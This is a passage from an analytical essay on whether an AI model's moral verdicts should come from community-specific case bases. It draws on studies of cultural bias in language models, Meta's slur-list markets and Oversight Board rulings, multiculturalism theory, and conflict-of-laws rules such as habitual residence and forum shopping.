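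But the trained models also gave nearly the same answers for people from different countries. Real respondents score 37.9 on a measure of diversity, while the untrained models scored between 17 and 32 and the trained ones below 11. When asked how often they attend religious services, the trained models heavily favored the most common human answer, which only 39% of people had chosen. Zhang and colleagues had picked varied answers for the training data, but that wasn't enough to keep the models' answers varied. The training sets had only 20 respondents per country, and a larger effort might do better. Still, a company that looked only at average agreement would have considered this training a success.

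### How skewed are the models themselves?

Most evidence of cultural skew concerns language models, not case bases. It is still relevant because a model may write the variants, select which retrieved cases apply and turn the verdict into a reply. A model skewed toward A's outlook might, for example, mark too many of B's cases as "doesn't apply". Chen and Zhang's experiment didn't test for this, since each group used only its own cases.

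Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025), in *EvalMORAAL*, asked 20 models how acceptable people in various countries find things like divorce, gambling and political violence. They compared the answers with two surveys covering 64 countries and 23 topics. The correlation averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest. The paper calls this a 21-point gap, meaning a difference of 0.21 in correlation, not 21 percentage points in accuracy. All the prompts were in English, and the models date from 2020 to 2025, so newer ones may do better. The best models already reached a correlation of about 0.9 on one of the surveys.

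That study measures models' knowledge of other countries, not the values in their advice. A model may correctly report that most people in a country disapprove of divorce and still recommend one to a user there. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested advice directly by having Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer ten personal dilemmas for users from ten countries, in up to seven languages. Two other language models rated how individualist each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers would suggest. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria, but the advice for Japan was 0.43 points less individualist than the surveys would suggest.

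The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The study puts ratings of advice and a country's average survey answers on the same scale, though the survey question is sometimes only loosely related to the advice. For example, it compares advice about arranged marriage with a question about divorce. Germany's gap was 0.68 points, not far below India's 0.82, so distance from the West can't fully explain the gaps.

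Other studies find that models flatten moral differences between cultures. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) had six open models answer a 36-item moral questionnaire as people from 19 cultural contexts, 50 times for each context. Human answers vary a lot between cultures, especially on authority, loyalty and purity, but Llama 3.1 8B's answers varied much less. Mistral 7B's answers differed significantly between cultures on only two items.

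The effect wasn't uniform. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers differed between cultures on 34 of the 36 items, although these differences may be small even where they are statistically significant. Larger models weren't consistently closer to people's answers. Mistral's large model was closer than its small one, while Qwen's was further away.

*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) used a more open-ended task. People from 14 countries, each with its own language, wrote down the moral of the same 14 stories, as did seven models. The morals from GPT-4o and Gemini resembled the human ones, and human evaluators preferred them, but they varied less across languages and drew on fewer values than the human morals. Two readers who shared a language wrote only slightly more similar morals than two who didn't, so much of the lost variety may be among individuals rather than between language groups.

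Models also misrepresent particular societies. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, compared models' estimates of moral norms in 48 nations with surveys of about 90,000 people. The estimates were more accurate for Western societies and stereotyped others, especially in the Middle East. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, which describes the research on GPT models, reports that the models overestimated how much people care about preventing harm and underestimated how much they value purity. A developer who used a model in place of local judges to save money would introduce these errors into the case base.

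Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) report the finding closest to the diagnosis example in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*. They compared one model's moral judgments in several languages with surveys of the corresponding populations. The model's judgments on personal and bioethical questions clustered around values typical of rich Western countries, but its judgments on political violence were more spread out.

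None of these measurements is precise. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave twelve models ten survey questions many times, with different wordings and random seeds. In 42% of the combinations of model and question, this variation was larger than the differences between models. Changing the tone of the prompt could move a model on a map of cultural values by as much as the distance between two countries. Yet under neutral prompts, all ten models that answered enough questions landed in the map's self-expression half, where Western countries tend to be. So the models' shared lean toward self-expression looks real, but claims that one model is closer to a given country than another model is deserve little trust.

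Using a model from another country might not help. Four of the ten models in the self-expressive half were Chinese. *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) audited more than 20 Chinese and Western models and concluded that neither group works well across cultures.

### Is it wrong to export norms?

A shared base can give users in B the wrong verdict by B's standards, and there is also a moral objection to A deciding for them. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) warns that a model deployed in a hundred countries carries one population's moral defaults into all of them. With a shared base, people in B didn't choose most of the judges and can't see the vote. If some differences between communities are legitimate, A's greater numbers don't give it the authority to settle those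 differences for B.

This objection doesn't apply to verdicts that rest on a factual mistake, or to requests that both communities would refuse. It is also weaker when foreign cases are persuasive rather than binding, since B's own judgment can then override them.

Defenders of a shared base can reply that it treats like users alike. Two daughters who send the same request get the same answer, wherever they live. That is an advantage over a system that guesses people's values from their address. But the daughters' situations differ in a way that matters if the father in A would expect his family to bear the news and the father in B would feel betrayed. A shared base could include that difference as a key dimension, so that the verdict depends on what the father would want. I suspect this would resolve many apparent cultural conflicts.

 

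It wouldn't resolve all of them, because some people in B may think the assistant should refuse to write the letter whatever the father would want. Equal treatment doesn't settle whether to refuse, since the assistant would treat the daughters equally if it helped both or refused both.

A better reply, in my view, is that some exported norms protect people who disagree with their own community.

 

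In Jeripity Venkata's study, the largest gaps between advice and local opinion concerned arranged marriage and women's careers after marriage. A woman who asks whether she has to give up her job may be looking for a way out of the local norm. Advice that matched the national average would push her to follow that norm, and so would advice from a local base that used the most common verdict.

The reply is strongest when users are deciding about their own lives. It is a weaker defense of shared bases in general, because a shared base protects only the dissenters who agree with the dominant community. Someone in A who believes that patients should always know gets no help from a base full of A's cases. When the decision affects someone else, an exported norm may protect the wrong person. The daughter in B is a dissenter too, and A's verdict helps her deceive a father whose own community would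 have protected him. A few universal minimum standards could protect dissenters more directly than a shared base, whose protection depends on which community supplied the most cases.

Defenders can also point out that local judges and whoever appoints them have power of their own. A government could choose judges who share its views, and a hospital could choose doctors who find silence convenient. The Chinese studies of cancer disclosure suggest how much the choice matters. A dissenter may have more to fear from judges picked by a local authority than from strangers abroad who have no stake in the family's affairs.

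But a company that runs a shared base also appoints its judges, and people in B probably have less influence over the company than over their own institutions. So the reply is not a general reason to prefer a shared base. It does mean that anyone who objects to exported norms should also ask who picked the local judges, and whether those judges included people in the father's position.

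## Where one community's case base ends and another's begins

Filtering cases by origin protects a small community's verdict only if someone has already decided who belongs to that community. The invented communities A and B have clear borders, but real communities overlap, and a developer who wants local bases must choose what kind of group gets one. It could be a state, the speakers of a language, a religion, a profession, an online community, or any group a person claims as their own.

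Every boundary between communities will group together some people who judge differently and separate some who judge alike. Whoever draws the boundary also gets some control over the verdicts.

### Six possible units

| Unit | Groups together | Separates | Who draws the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | All the ethnic and religious groups in a country | Families on either side of a border | Governments |
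| Language | Ecuadorians and Spaniards | French and Dutch speakers in Brussels who use the same hospitals | Whoever decides what counts as a separate dialect |
| Religion | Strict and lapsed members in every country | Neighbors of different faiths who agree about the case | Religious authorities or the members themselves |
| Profession | Doctors trained under very different customs | Doctors and their own patients | Licensing bodies |
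| Online community | People who share an interest and little else | Members of one household | Moderators |
| Self-declared membership | People who mean different things by one label | People who agree but choose different labels | The user, from options that someone else wrote |

Spanish is the main language of about twenty countries. Mexico has almost forty times as many people as Uruguay, so in a single Spanish base Uruguayans would be in the same position as B in a pooled one. Even a word's tone can depend on where and how people use it. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's handling of posts on Facebook and Instagram, considered an example in *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026). A user in Ecuador had called a friend "cholo". In much of Latin America the word has been an insult for Indigenous and mestizo people from poorer backgrounds, but Ecuadorians often use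 it affectionately.

Dividing by country would give Ecuador and Uruguay their own bases, but it works badly in a country with several legal and moral traditions. Nigerian courts apply customary law, Islamic law and common law inherited from Britain, and twelve northern states also have Islamic criminal codes. A single Nigerian base would have to favor one tradition on many questions about marriage and inheritance. Splitting it by region would put Christians in Kano and Muslims in Lagos under bases that don't fit their traditions.

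A case base for all Muslims would group Nigerian Muslims, who mostly follow the Maliki school of Islamic law, with Indian Muslims, who mostly follow the Hanafi school. Someone would also have to decide who speaks for the faith and whether a person who no longer practices it still belongs.

Dividing case bases by state or by language can put a diaspora in the wrong group. An American base would put the older Korean Americans from the Los Angeles survey with a much larger group that judges differently. A Korean-language base would put them with people in South Korea, who may also judge differently, since emigrants may well keep attitudes that have since changed in their home country.

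A profession is a sensible unit for questions about how to do a job, such as whether a lawyer may reveal what a client has confessed, but a poor one when the consequences fall on people outside it. If American doctors had judged the cases in 1961, their verdict would have been to hide cancer diagnoses from patients, most of whom probably wanted to know.

Online communities have the clearest borders, which is partly why Chen and Zhang could test their method on Reddit. But a forum's authority is narrow. The moderators of r/Coronavirus can decide which comments to allow there, but people don't join the forum for rulings on wider moral questions, such as how to treat a dying parent.

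Self-declared membership suits a diaspora best, because a Korean American can say which community's judgments fit. But it also lets people choose a case base because of the verdict they expect from it. The daughter who wants the false letter can declare only her own community, even though her father's may matter more.

A developer could record several facts about each judge and check which best predicts the verdicts, instead of choosing a unit in advance. The developer could check, for example, whether separating verdicts by religion, language or age raises agreement more than separating them by ethnicity. The best unit might well differ by kind of case.

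This would require sensitive data about the judges. It could also produce groups that nobody recognizes as communities, such as the Moral Machine cluster that includes both Japan and Saudi Arabia. No one could speak or complain on behalf of such a group.

### How Meta divides the world into markets

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans slurs everywhere but decides market by market which words count as slurs. It told the Oversight Board that a market is "a combination of country(ies) and language(s)/dialect(s)". Combining country and language lets Meta treat Mexican and European Spanish differently, which it couldn't do by language alone.

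Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022) explains how Meta adds a word to a list. A regional team studies what the word means locally, how people use it in ordinary speech and how common it is on Meta's platforms. The team may consult news articles and academic studies, and it must collect and assess at least 50 pieces of content containing the word. Policy teams then check the evidence against Meta's global definition of a slur. The lists come with guidance on permitted uses, such as applying the word to oneself or condemning it.

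Meta's reply to the Board, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures of Derogatory Words in Arabic*, describes another step. Once the content policy teams are satisfied, public policy and communications teams review the word with government regulation and local culture in mind. Local staff therefore supply most of the evidence but don't make the final decision. A moral case base that copied this step would give a say in its verdicts to people whose job includes managing the company's relations with governments.

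Software then sends posts to human reviewers according to language and region, and language generally counts for more. The Southern Cone queue, for example, takes posts from Chile, Uruguay, Argentina and Paraguay that are mainly in Spanish. A "catch-all" rule covers posts in a language that the local market doesn't handle, so a French post from Argentina goes to the French queues.

If a post contains a slur in a different language from the rest of the text, the software highlights the word as being on another market's list. It does this in every market's queue so that reviewers can notice slurs that aren't on their local list. The reviewer then looks for a permitted use. If there is none and the context is unclear, Meta leans toward treating the post as a violation.

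The choice of queue affects what a reviewer knows and sees. Meta (2022) says it hires Spanish speakers from Mexico, not Spain, to review Mexican content. In its description of reviewer training, Meta also says the review tool highlights slurs according to the region where the review takes place.

These rules still fit some people poorly. Most Paraguayans speak Guaraní, but the Southern Cone queue is for Spanish. The catch-all sends a post to the markets most relevant for its language, which for Guaraní presumably means the Southern Cone again.

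A diaspora has the opposite problem, because the catch-all sends its posts abroad. One user in the Board's 2026 decision filmed a video in Berlin in which they spoke Turkish, used a Turkish slur for gay men about themselves, and joked about shocking the other Turks in the city. Under the published rule, a Turkish post from Germany would go to reviewers for Turkey, although the speaker and the people they were joking about lived in Germany. Meta wrongly removed the video, but the routing may not have caused the mistake, since Meta allows people to use slurs about themselves in every market.

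In 2022 the Board also couldn't tell whether the ban on a listed word covered posts written in the market, posts viewed there, or posts anywhere. Meta's explanation describes the routing and flagging but doesn't answer this question. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta says it removes content that violates its policies from its entire platform, but may restrict access to content that only breaks local law. So it seems a decision based on one market's list can remove a post for readers in every other market.

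### What has changed since 2022

Meta's page on the lists was still dated August 2022 in August 2026, but parts of the system had changed. The Oversight Board's *Political dispute ahead of Turkish elections* (2023) records a new definition of a slur, which changed the test for every local list. Until May 2023, Meta defined slurs as inherently offensive words that served as insulting labels for a protected characteristic, such as race or religion. Since then, it has defined them as words that inherently create "an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" on the basis of such a characteristic.

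The audits have changed too. In 2022 Meta described a yearly audit in which operational and regional teams decide whether each word is still offensive enough to stay on the list. By June 2025, according to Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), it was running extra audits around elections and during crises. But Meta has told the Board that how often it audits depends on its resources, including regional expertise. If so, markets where Meta has few experts may wait longest for corrections.

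An audit of a slur list can find phrases that never belonged on it and words whose meaning has changed. The Turkish expression for "servant of the British" is a political insult that never belonged on the list, and Meta removed it in April 2023 after an audit of the Turkish list. The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* concerns "tugeges", a Kikuyu word that mocked Kikuyu voters during Kenya's 2022 election. People later began using it for blindly loyal voters of any ethnicity.

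Meta added "tugeges" to its list for Swahili markets in January 2024, more than a year after the election. It removed the word in July 2025, after the Board had questioned the listing and just before that year's audit began. While the word was listed, Meta's automated system deleted a political comment, which stayed down for five months. Kenya had good reason to worry about ethnic insults, since hate speech had contributed to deadly violence after an earlier election, but Meta's list was meant to be local and had fallen behind local usage.

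Meta is also bringing in outside organizations earlier. According to its report on the second half of 2025, it has asked its advisers, called Trusted Partners, to suggest new words in high-risk countries. It also planned to consult them on disputed words and to update the 2022 page after the audit.

The biggest change may be in who reviews content. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced a gradual move to AI enforcement, with people still writing the policies and making the most difficult decisions. Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages, and the new ones cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. On the same day, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would rely less on outside contractors.

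Markets existed partly to find reviewers who understood the posts, which matters less if one system reads nearly every language. Someone must still decide which meaning counts when a word is harmless in one country and offensive in another. Meta didn't mention the slur lists in its announcement.

### From words to moral judgments

A local case base could copy several of these features. It could combine country and language, have a default for people who fit no base, and require evidence before anyone adds a case. It could also date its judgments and review them every year. The yearly reviews may be the most useful feature, because moral opinion changes, as vocabulary does.

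Other features depend on the task being simple. Software can recognize a listed word wherever it appears, unless the word is misspelled or has a double meaning. It can't recognize a moral case so easily, because someone first has to decide which facts matter. The flags for other markets' slurs rely on exact recognition. If an assistant flagged every request that resembled a case from another community, it would flag the daughter's letter in both A and B. The flags would show that the communities disagree, but not which of them should decide.

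Meta's evidence also shows how people use words, which is a different question from what an assistant should do. Fifty posts can show that people use a word as an insult, but fifty requests for a false letter would show that families want such letters, not whether an assistant should write them. People have to judge the cases to settle that, and it matters who those people are.

Meta applies the same moral rules in every market. A regional team can show that a word is harmless locally, but it can't decide that slurs are acceptable there. The lists record the local facts Meta needs to apply one global rule. They show that a company can organize local knowledge on a large scale, but they offer little support for letting communities reach different moral verdicts.

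Some disagreements about AI may need only this more modest kind of local base. For instance, if A and B agree that the father's wishes should decide, each could record what its own patients usually want.

A default against the risky option is also easier to defend for slurs than for the letter. When Meta wrongly removes a post, the writer loses some freedom to speak, but Meta can restore the post later. The assistant may wrong the father by helping with the letter or wrong the family by refusing, and a dying man may not live long enough for a correction.

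Even slurs are difficult to moderate when context matters. All five posts in the Board's 2026 decision used slurs about the speaker or in a positive way, and Meta had removed them all despite its written exceptions for such uses. One was a Hindi video about Udaiya Chamar, who fought British rule in the 19th century. "Chamar" has been an insult for members of India's Dalit communities, who have reclaimed it over the past decade. Five selected appeals can't show how often such mistakes happen. But all five involved exceptions that require a reviewer to consider who is speaking and why, and moral cases nearly always require that kind of judgment.

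### Minorities inside a community

Giving community B its own case base stops community A from outvoting it, but a majority within B can still outvote everyone else there. The Polish word "murzyn", used for a Black person, shows how this can happen in a single market. Meta considered the word in 2023 but left it off its Polish slur list, saying the word had historically been neutral and its similarity to other words could lead to wrongful removals.

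Some Polish speakers consider the word "murzyn" neutral. Black-led groups in Poland have campaigned against it, and in 2020 the Polish Language Council called it archaic and pejorative. In the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), most members gave particular weight to the view of the people the word describes and recommended listing it as a slur, while a minority wanted clearer evidence that it intimidates people. Meta instead classed it as a "proxy term", which means that using the word to attack people breaks its rules but using the word alone doesn't.

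Black Poles would have had almost no influence on a vote of all Polish speakers. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) therefore recommends that Meta regularly consult minorities targeted by slurs, country by country and culture by culture. People building a moral case base could likewise seek out judges in the position of those a decision affects. This is harder than for slurs, which have an obvious target, because a request may affect a patient, a spouse and several children in different ways.

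Political theorists have argued about this problem for decades. Susan Moller Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, describes a tension between promoting women's equality and preserving disadvantaged or endangered cultural groups. If a group gets the right to run its own affairs, its most powerful members will probably exercise that right, and may use it to keep women subordinate. According to a review in Times Higher Education, Okin's central argument is that group rights would strengthen the elites within minority cultures.

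For a case base, this objection applies first to how a developer might choose the judges. The easiest way to recruit them is through established organizations, whose leaders may not represent the women, the young or the dissenters. Bhikhu Parekh writes in *Varied Moral World* that Okin thinks a minority culture's self-proclaimed leaders, almost always male, should not be its only spokesmen. A developer could meet this part of the objection by recruiting women directly, letting them judge in private and reporting their verdicts separately.

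Okin also argues that some cultures teach women to think little of themselves and to accept their position. In that case, even a private and representative vote could approve a harmful rule. This worry is serious but hard to limit, since an outsider could dismiss any answer they disliked by saying the women had been taught to give it. Separating the verdicts by age, education or experience of life elsewhere might help by showing whether support for a rule depends on having known no alternative.

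Some of Okin's critics answer that outside reform can be unjust too, especially when the reformers have a history of oppressing the group. Others, according to the Diversity Reading List's summary of the debate, want to be selective about group rights rather than abandon them. The philosopher Will Kymlicka offers a way to do this. In *Culture Constrains*, Janet Halley describes his view that a group can protect itself from outsiders without threatening the freedom of its own members.

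Binding local cases stop community A's judgments from applying in community B, but they also impose B's usual verdict on people in B who disagree with it. A developer could still keep A's cases from binding anyone in B, but make B's own cases only persuasive when a user's decision affects nobody else. If a woman in B asked whether she must give up her job, the assistant would then tell her what her community thinks without treating it as an order.

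### The right to leave

Chandran Kukathas, another political theorist, would let groups govern themselves even when they treat some members badly, provided that members are free to leave. He bases a group's authority on its members' acquiescence rather than the value of its culture. He thinks people may associate on terms that outsiders find unjust, and that a state that imposes its own idea of justice on every group would be dangerous. Members may lose a great deal by leaving, but Kukathas holds that they are still free to go.

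Okin answered that a formal right to leave is worth little to many women, because those with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. A girl who leaves school early, marries young and learns to see life outside her community as shameful may be unable to use that right.

Someone an AI company assigns to a case base is in an even weaker position in one respect, because they never joined. Software may have placed them there because of their location or the language they wrote in. They may not know the base exists, so their continued use of the assistant doesn't show that they accept it. To leave, they would have to move or write in another language, depending on how the software placed them. Kukathas's argument doesn't justify binding people on those terms.

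Leaving a base could be much easier than leaving a community. The assistant could tell users which base it is using and offer a setting to change it. A woman could then stop receiving B's verdicts without giving up her home, her faith or her family. She would need to choose a replacement, either another community's base or a general default. She might also want to keep B's advice on funerals but not on marriage. If her husband can see the account, the setting would have to be private.

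Easy exit would also change the base that people leave. Suppose 70% of the judges in B say "decline" and 30% say "help". If half of those who say "help" switch to another base and stop judging cases for B, the share saying "decline" rises to 82%, although nobody has changed their mind. The remaining dissenters would be more isolated. The company could reduce this effect by letting people keep judging B's cases after they stop following its verdicts.

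The right to leave also doesn't protect anyone outside the conversation. If the daughter in B switches to A's base, the assistant writes the false letter. Her father loses the protection B's verdict gave him, and he may not know she is using an assistant. The company could limit the right to decisions about the user's own life, but then the assistant would have to tell those apart from decisions that mainly affect someone else.

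## Travelers, migrants and forum shopping

Some fact must assign a person to a case base before they can leave it. Lawyers call such a fact a connecting factor. It might be the person's home, nationality or language, or the place where something happened. Courts have long needed connecting factors because people marry in one country, work in another and own a house in a third. Private international law, also known as conflict of laws, determines whose rules apply to them.

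An AI assistant could use five connecting factors to choose a case base: the user's present location, their habitual residence (where their life is centered), their origin (birthplace or nationality), the language of the request, and their own choice of base.

The table applies each factor to three requests for a false letter that hides a diagnosis. In the first, the daughter from community B asks for the letter to her father while she is on a two-week holiday in A. In the second, a man who moved from B to A thirty years ago wants to hide a diagnosis from his wife, who moved with him. In the third, the sick father lives in B, his daughter in A and his son in a third community, C, and the siblings make the request together in a group chat with the assistant.

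| Factor | Personal data needed | Tourist from B | Migrant from B | Siblings in A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present location | Rough position at every request | A, then B after the flight home | A, but B during a visit | A for her, C for him |
| Habitual residence | Address, and in hard cases a history of stays, work and family ties | B | Probably A | A for her, C for him |
| Origin | Birthplace or nationality, which may reveal ethnicity | B | B, permanently | B, if both were born there |
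| Language | None beyond the request | B, or unclear if she writes in English | Changes with the language he uses | Whichever language they share |
| Own choice | A stored preference, which may reveal religion | Any | Any | No answer if they choose differently |

### A two-week trip

If the daughter's current location determines which cases apply, the assistant follows A's cases during her holiday and writes the letter. When she gets home and asks it to correct a date, it follows B's cases and declines to work on a letter it wrote a week earlier. Her father was in B the whole time, and his illness has not changed.

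But location is the best factor for other questions the same tourist might ask. If she asks whether she may photograph a funeral procession outside her hotel, it makes sense to follow A's judgment because the mourners belong to A. Using her habitual residence or origin would give her B's answer. Using her language would do the same if she wrote in B's language, but if she wrote in English, it might select a country that has nothing to do with the trip.

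European law also treats different parts of a trip differently. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1128* (2017), someone who pays for a streaming service and travels to another EU country counts as still using it at home, so they can watch the same films. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* (2008), known as Rome I, determines which country's law governs a contract. It normally gives consumers the protection of the law where they live, but not for services that a business supplies entirely abroad. The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Consumer Contracts (PIL)* (2012) lists hotel bookings and holiday language courses among the excluded services, and calls the exclusion unfortunate.

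An assistant could apply cases from the user's home to questions about home, and local cases to questions about the place the user is visiting. It would then have to work out which kind of question it had received. Some questions are both, such as whether a tourist who falls ill abroad should tell her family.

### Thirty years abroad

For the man who moved from B to A, origin is the least sensible basis for choosing which cases apply, because it keeps the couple under B's cases for life, even if they have taken A's nationality and haven't been back to B in decades.

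Habitual residence puts the couple under A's cases. This seems right for the husband, who has spent most of his adult life there, but may be wrong for his wife if she has mainly spoken B's language and spent time with people from B. Language might capture that difference better, as it partly did among the Mexican Americans in the Los Angeles survey. But a man who writes about work in A's language and about his wife in B's could get both verdicts on the same letter, depending on which language he used.

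Determining habitual residence also takes judgment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 650/2012* (2012), which covers inheritance, requires an overall assessment of a dead person's last years, including how long and how regularly they stayed in a country and why. Someone who worked abroad for a long time may still count as resident in their home country if their family and social life remained there. Thirty years in A therefore don't automatically make someone habitually resident there. The research service of the European Parliament (2013) notes that residence can be difficult to prove because the concept has no strict definition. A handbook for notaries, CNUE (2025), still lists retirees, cross-border workers and expatriates as cases that need guidance.

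A court can take months over one estate, while an assistant would have to decide within seconds for millions of people. To be as careful as a court, it would need a file on where each user sleeps, works and spends time with family. Few people would want an AI company to keep such a file, even if it led to moral advice that suited them better.

The streaming rules offer a model that collects less data. When a customer signs up, the provider can use at most two of eleven listed checks, such as an identity card, bank details or a utility bill. An internet address or the customer's own declaration isn't enough alone. The provider can use the data only to verify residence and must destroy it as soon as the check is done. A developer could copy these limits and accept more mistakes about people who don't live at a single address. But the rules work partly because mistakes do little harm. A customer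 whose residence is misjudged loses access to some films on holiday, and the regulation doesn't even specify how many weeks "temporarily present" can last.

### One family, three countries

In the group chat, choosing a case base by location or by residence gives two bases for one question. The assistant could use the base of whoever typed the request, but then the siblings would get different answers in the same conversation, and the one who wanted the letter could get it by making the request. Combining the cases from A and C would recreate the pooled vote on a small scale. Choosing by origin gives a single base if both siblings were born in B, but no longer does once the son's wife joins the chat.

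None of these methods takes the father's connections into account, although he is the one who will read the letter. Inheritance law avoids this problem by first settling whose connections count. Under the European Union's rules, the law of the place where the dead person habitually lived normally governs the whole estate, wherever the heirs and the property are. A similar rule for the letter would start with the father, who lives in B, so B's cases would apply to both siblings and also to the daughter on holiday in A. For the migrant, the assistant would consider his wife's connections instead of his.

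Some family questions center on more than one person. If siblings ask how to divide the cost of their father's care, each of them has something at stake. Divorce law deals with two such people and uses an ordered list of rules to choose which country's law applies. According to *Commission's Proposal on Applicable Law to Divorce* (2010), a summary of a plan for EU rules, the default is the law of the country where both spouses live. If they live apart, it is the law of the country where they last lived together, if one of them still lives there. An assistant could use a similar list for siblings, but they might have nothing on it in common.

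Starting with the affected person requires personal data about someone who never agreed to the assistant's terms and may not know it exists. The assistant needs to know where the father lives, and perhaps where he comes from. The daughter can usually supply this, but he can't correct her if she gets it wrong.

### Rules that stop at a border

Large platforms rely heavily on users' current location, mostly to decide what they can see. For example, when Meta restricts content under local law, the restriction applies only in that country. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) record more than 27 million such restrictions on Facebook and Instagram in the second half of 2025, down from more than 35 million in the first half. Most of the fall was in automated blocks in Indonesia. Because a few countries oblige Meta to restrict content automatically and at scale, the totals are a poor measure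 of how often it weighs a local objection case by case.

A government can also report a post under Meta's own rules instead of its national law. SMEX, a digital rights organization that works on the Middle East and North Africa, points out that the post then disappears worldwide. The same complaint can have a local or a global effect depending on which procedure the government uses. Case bases could have the same weakness if B's officials could propose cases for both B's base and a shared one. They would have a reason to choose the shared one whenever they wanted to influence people outside B.

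The best-known ruling on how far a local norm should reach is *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in 2019. Since 2014, people in the EU have been able to ask a search engine to delist certain links, which means not showing them when someone searches for the person's name. In 2015 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, ordered Google to delist links on every version of its search engine. Google did so only on the versions for EU countries, and later offered to block the links for anyone searching from the person's home country. The CNIL thought this insufficient and fined Google €100,000.

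The court accepted that only worldwide delisting would protect people fully, because what someone finds abroad can still harm a person at home. But it noted that many other countries don't recognize the right, or strike a different balance between privacy and access to information, and that EU legislators had not chosen to extend the right beyond the EU. So EU law requires Google to delist on the versions for all member states and to prevent people searching from the EU from reaching the links, or at least "seriously discourage" them. It neither requires nor forbids worldwide delisting, which a national authority can still order after weighing privacy against access to information.

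While the case was pending, the connecting factor changed from the user's choice to the user's present location. At first, users could choose a national version of Google by typing its domain name. Google then began to select the version based on the user's presumed location, whatever domain name they typed, which made it practical to enforce a rule for one region.

If an assistant followed this ruling closely, B's verdict would protect the father from requests made in B but not from a daughter who lives in A. That gap is worse than the one the court left for search engines, because the person most likely to send him a false letter is a close relative. The court held back mainly because worldwide delisting would keep information from readers in countries that value access to it more highly. That reason is weaker here, since if the assistant declined to write one letter to a man in B, the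 daughter would be almost the only person in A to lose anything.

The court acknowledged that the public's interest in a link could differ between EU member states, but still made EU-wide delisting the normal rule. It could do this partly because national authorities have a procedure for reaching one binding decision together. Communities A and B have no such procedure, so a developer who wanted a common answer for both would have to create one.

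### Law that follows religion

Some countries assign people to a body of family law by religion instead of by territory. In most of India, one statute governs Hindu marriages and Muslim law governs Muslim marriages, while Christians and Parsis have their own statutes. Couples of any faith can also choose a civil marriage. Assignment by religion suits people who move within the country, since a Hindu who moves from Chennai to Delhi keeps the same marriage law. But a person who changes religion may come under a different law.

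The Indian Supreme Court dealt with this in *Sarla Mudgal v Union of India* (1995). Hindu law allows a man one wife, and Muslim law as India applies it allows up to four. Several husbands who had married under Hindu law had converted to Islam and married again without divorcing. One petitioner was a second wife who had converted with her husband so that they could marry. He later returned to Hinduism and promised to support his first wife. The second wife, still a Muslim, complained that neither community's law now protected her.

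The court held that conversion did not end the first marriage, that the second marriage was void, and that the husband could be guilty of bigamy. The men were free to change their religion, but they couldn't use the change to escape their existing obligations to their wives. This suggests that switching case bases should affect new matters but not existing obligations. The ruling also shows that a well-meant rule can leave someone poorly protected, because a void marriage did little for the second wife.

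The ruling apparently didn't end the practice, even though the Supreme Court confirmed its position five years later. The Law Commission of India's *Preventing Bigamy via Conversion to Islam* (2009) describes married men who convert because they believe they can then marry again without a divorce. The Commission proposed writing the rule into statute.

In the same judgment, the Supreme Court called for a single civil code for all Indians. Critics object that the Court blamed the variety of personal laws for what individual men had done, and that opponents of minority rights have used the judgment ever since. Similarly, a few people who exploit the differences between communities can make a single shared case base look necessary, even though a narrow rule about existing obligations may be enough to stop them.

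### What counts as forum shopping

Lawyers would call the converted husbands' behavior forum shopping, a term that usually refers to choosing a court. The term has no agreed definition, and Bookman (2016), in *The Unsung Virtues of Global Forum Shopping*, distinguishes three. The broadest is choosing the most favorable court among those available. The second covers only choices made with an improper motive, and the third only choices of a court with little connection to the dispute.

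Bookman illustrates the difference with a plane crash in Scotland that led to *Piper Aircraft Co. v. Reyno*, a 1981 US Supreme Court case. The victims' families were Scottish, but the manufacturers were American, and the families' lawyer sued in California. The manufacturers had the case moved to a federal court and then to Pennsylvania, where one of them had built the plane. They then persuaded the courts to dismiss it by arguing that it belonged in Scotland, and the families never sued there. Under the broad definition, both sides shopped at every step. Under the definition based on connections, the families did nothing wrong by suing American companies in the United States. The definition based on motive gives no clear answer, because each side wanted to win. Bookman calls that definition circular, since judges tend to identify improper motives by asking whether someone was forum shopping.

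For case bases, forum shopping can be defined more exactly as choosing a base, or changing the fact that assigns the user to one, because of the verdict the user expects on a particular request. This covers the daughter who changes her setting to A's base after the assistant declines to write the letter. It doesn't cover the migrant who chose B's base because he feels more at home with B's customs, years before his wife fell ill.

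The economist John Kay makes a similar distinction in commercial law between choosing a law before a dispute and shopping for a forum afterwards. The timing matters because someone who chooses in advance accepts the verdicts they will dislike along with those they want. Timing is also easier to check than motive, since the assistant has a record of when a user changed the setting and what they asked just before.

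However, timing doesn't show whether a choice is wrong. Suppose the woman in B who asked whether she must give up her job dislikes the answer and switches to A's base. She is forum shopping by this definition, but she doesn't seem to have wronged anyone. The daughter does the same thing, but her switch removes a protection that B gives her father. Someone could also switch months in advance as part of a plan to deceive a relative. The more important test is whether the choice removes a protection that another person has reason to rely on.

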